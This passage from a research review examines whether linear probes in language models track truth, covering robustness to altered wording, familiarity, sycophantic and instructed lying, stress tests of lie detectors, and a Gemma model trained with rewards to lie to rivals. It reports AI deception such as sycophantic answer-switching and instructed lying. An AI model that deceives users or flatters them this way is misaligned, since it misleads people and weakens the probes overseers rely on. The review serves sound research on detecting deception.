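| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, simple statements | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| Gemma 3 4B, simple statements | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

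Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but a slope standardised in both variables cannot fall below −1, so the numbers are useful mainly for comparison with one another. A flat slope is also ambiguous, because a probe that scores poorly from the start has little room to fall. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes for this reason, as its probe started at only 0.59. The linear probe for Gemma 3 4B has a slope of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00, which could mean that the probe never worked.

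Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth are brittle. They retrained the probes, so a change of direction alone can't explain the decline. But they chose the layer that worked best on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. A model may need more layers to work out a garbled sentence, as Llama did for sums.

The model may also have failed to understand the altered text. A typo can hide which city a sentence is about, and a changed digit in an atomic number makes a true statement false while its label stays the same. The model's own answers also got worse, which is consistent with this explanation. Haller and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on only the questions that the model answers correctly, and the MLP probe's slope was −0.67, compared with −0.53 for the full set. However, the model had answered the original versions of these questions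 correctly, which does not show that it understood the altered ones. Researchers could ask the model to restore each altered statement and keep only those it restores correctly.

For most of the alterations, perplexity seems to be a reasonable measure of how unfamiliar the text is to the model. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, Haller and colleagues counted how often each six-token sequence occurs in those data. Data sets with rarer sequences had higher perplexity (frequency and perplexity correlated at −0.69), and the probes also did worse on them. Translation is an exception, because it lowered AUROC sharply without a measurable rise in perplexity. It is also the best evidence that the loss lies in the representation, since Llama 3.1 handles French and Spanish well, although machine translation can introduce errors.

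These results do not show that truth probes detect familiar wording, because the true and false statements within each altered data set are equally garbled, so unfamiliarity cannot separate them. The results show that truth is harder to decode from unfamiliar text, which would also happen if the model represented truth but had to recognise the words first. Negation did not make truth harder to decode once the probes were retrained, which suggests that the earlier failures on negated sentences came from the probes' training data.

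Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested familiarity more directly, on 21 models, in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. Some of their statements are about well-known fiction, such as one that puts Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others use invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The researchers relabelled one of these groups as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many real truths it no longer classified as true. Relabelling the statements with invented names generally caused more losses than relabelling the fiction. We would expect this if the probe relied on familiarity, because familiar fiction would already be close to the true statements. But the fiction could also be close to them because much of it is true within its story.

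### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility along with several others in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected statements whose truth depends on definitions, facts about the world, logic, a work of fiction or ethical judgement. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, linear probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, so a probe trained on geography or science also classifies "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true.

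They then tested two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular option. If the model switched to the expert's option, they counted the new answer as a lie. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then counted as the lie, because it was not what the user asked for.

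Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both. With expectation-inverted lying, a perfect detector of literal truth would score 0, because the labels are reversed, and a perfect detector of what the user expects would score 1. The probes seem to follow neither literal truth nor the user's expectations consistently.

The sycophancy test also replaces plain statements with difficult multiple-choice questions, which could explain the result. But Ying and colleagues compared the chat models with their base versions, which had no training as assistants. In two Llama chat models, factual probes scored 0.62 and 0.59 on sycophantic lying, compared with 0.74 in the base version. The question format cannot explain that difference. In the Qwen models, the difference appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

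A probe trained on all the data sets together worked well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single kind of truth fails to find it. However, the joint probe must classify true statements as honest in ordinary prompts and false ones as honest after the prompt about a dishonest person, so it cannot be detecting literal truth in both cases. It may be detecting whether the model's statement fits what the prompt asked for.

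### Truth or compliance

Other experiments separate truth from the request directly. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the researchers use the opposite labels from Ying and colleagues: a statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the model is playing a character. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three tests in which truth conflicts with another property:

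- Likelihood: the prompt contains wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the next wrong answer is likelier than the right one.
- The character's belief: the model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- Compliance: the user wants the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

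The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. All three probes learned from affirmative and negated statements about simple facts.

| Training data | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements alone | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Statements as the model's replies in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

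The simplest probe passed the first test, which supports Marks and Tegmark's finding that truth probes do more than measure likelihood. On the compliance test, its results were almost perfectly reversed, and nearly all the other earlier probes also did worse than chance. Adding questions with instructions to answer wrongly fixed this, though these questions directly targeted likelihood and compliance. The new probe also scored 0.976 on a harder test, in which true and false answers both follow a prompt to play someone like a flat-earther, compared with 0.607 for the simplest probe.

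However, a probe can pass all three tests without following truth. In Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe, which reads the activation after the model is asked whether it lied, passed them almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 with the role-playing prompts. It must have been following something that none of the three tests covers.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) explains why ordinary training data leave it unclear whether a probe detects truth or something correlated with it. In the paper's game, the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and reverse for a rival. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations gets identical labels for both and could learn to detect either. With rivals, the two are always opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the true value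 is exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the required answer.

In a version of Gemma-2-9B that learned through rewards to lie to rivals, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value at the last layer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals reached 1.000 on the same activations. A score near 0 therefore does not mean that the model has lost or hidden the truth. The prompt contains the secret value, though, so the second probe may be detecting a copy of it.

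### Directions that look different but agree

Ying and colleagues also asked why some probes transfer and others do not. The ordinary cosine between two probes' weights was a poor guide. A probe for definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, even though ordinary cosines between the probes were mostly close to zero. Activations in this model have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100, and differences between probes along the rest hardly affect their scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the cosine by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

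cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem almost opposite. The cosine weighted by variance is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the probes agree along the coordinate that varies most.

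The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of data sets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A close fit is partly to be expected, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes learned from that kind of data and is nearly always right about it, so a probe with similar scores must also do well. Calculating the weighted cosine also requires labelled examples of the new kind of data, so it cannot predict how a probe will do on a kind of lie that nobody has collected.

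The result shows that directions at right angles need not represent separate notions of truth. Ying and colleagues cite a study by Waïss Azizian and colleagues in which truth directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles. These small cosines are weaker evidence of separate notions than poor transfer is. The same caution applies to a result in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). *When Role-playing* found that the direction separating what people of an earlier era believed from what they considered false was nearly at right angles to its truth probe. The paper also acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

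### Erasing the shared directions

To look for directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues extended iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a probe on all the data sets, project out its direction, and repeat. This gives several directions that work broadly. The first was right about 85% of the time on logical statements and almost always on lies about insider trading.
2. Do the same for smaller groups of data sets, to remove what only some of them share.
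3. Train probes on each data set separately, using what is left.

Each of the last probes was accurate on its own data set and close to chance on the others. Ying and colleagues call their directions domain-specific truth directions, but a surface cue would also produce this pattern. A language model wrote most of the statements and their false versions, and it may have left different traces in each data set. To rule this out, researchers could test each direction on statements of the same kind from another source.

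Ying and colleagues also used LEACE to erase the information that predicts one kind of truth, then retrained probes on the other kinds. These probes still classified their own kind perfectly but transferred to only some of the others. So the kinds of truth seem to share directions in overlapping groups. When they fitted a model of this overlap, it gave most weight to directions shared by three to six data sets, and less to a fully general direction or to directions specific to one data set.

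### The general direction steers badly

To test whether a model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues added them to the MLP output at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 1,024 factual questions and paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured the change in

log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduced the ratio by about 7%. The effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the right answer and small when it favoured the wrong one. The helpful directions mostly made wrong answers less likely, without making right answers more likely.

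Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which is irrelevant to these questions. The direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm. They also suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that a probe can detect this sum even though the model does not use it as a unit. But effects this small must be compared with the effects of random directions of the same length, and the reported results cover only one steering strength.

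Marks and Tegmark found much larger effects when they steered Llama-2, but their model had to judge a finished statement as TRUE or FALSE, while here the model had to produce the fact itself. A direction could control how the model labels a statement without helping it recall facts.

### When a truth direction counts as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann showed that early truth probes failed on negated sentences. They later asked when a state inside a model is enough like a belief to be called one. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* proposes four requirements, which a model can meet to different degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

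Accuracy means that the decoded values are mostly right where the model should have true beliefs. Truth probes meet this requirement for simple facts. But it can only be tested on questions with settled answers, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Accuracy alone therefore can't show that a probe tracks truth rather than one of these properties. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a probe should abstain on statements that the model could not have learned or that are neither true nor false. A probe with only two answers has to classify "Norminsk is located in Jamoates" as true or false.

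Coherence means that the values fit together logically and stay the same when only the wording changes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on affirmative facts fail this test in layers 4 to 10, where a statement and its negation get similar scores. In later layers they do much better on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes for Llama-3.1-8B also transfer to statements with "or", though less well on several topics. Haller and colleagues also studied altered wording, but they trained a new probe for each alteration, whereas coherence requires one probe to work on both the original and the altered wording.

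Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. Levinstein and Herrmann count it as a different method if the direction stays the same but its sign flips between subjects. They are more flexible about layers, so reading simple facts from the middle layers and sums from later ones could still be uniform if researchers could predict where to look for each kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues' results are a first step towards predicting this, but even then the probes would still fail to transfer from two-city lists to five-city lists.

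The last requirement is that the model uses the state as a belief when it produces text. This is difficult to test without knowing the model's goal, since true beliefs help a liar as well as an honest speaker. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the general direction comes closest to uniformity, but adding it slightly lowered the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones. The directions that raised this relative probability work only for narrow kinds of statement. Levinstein and Herrmann allow that a model may have no state that meets all four requirements. They think it would then be much less useful to say that the model has beliefs.
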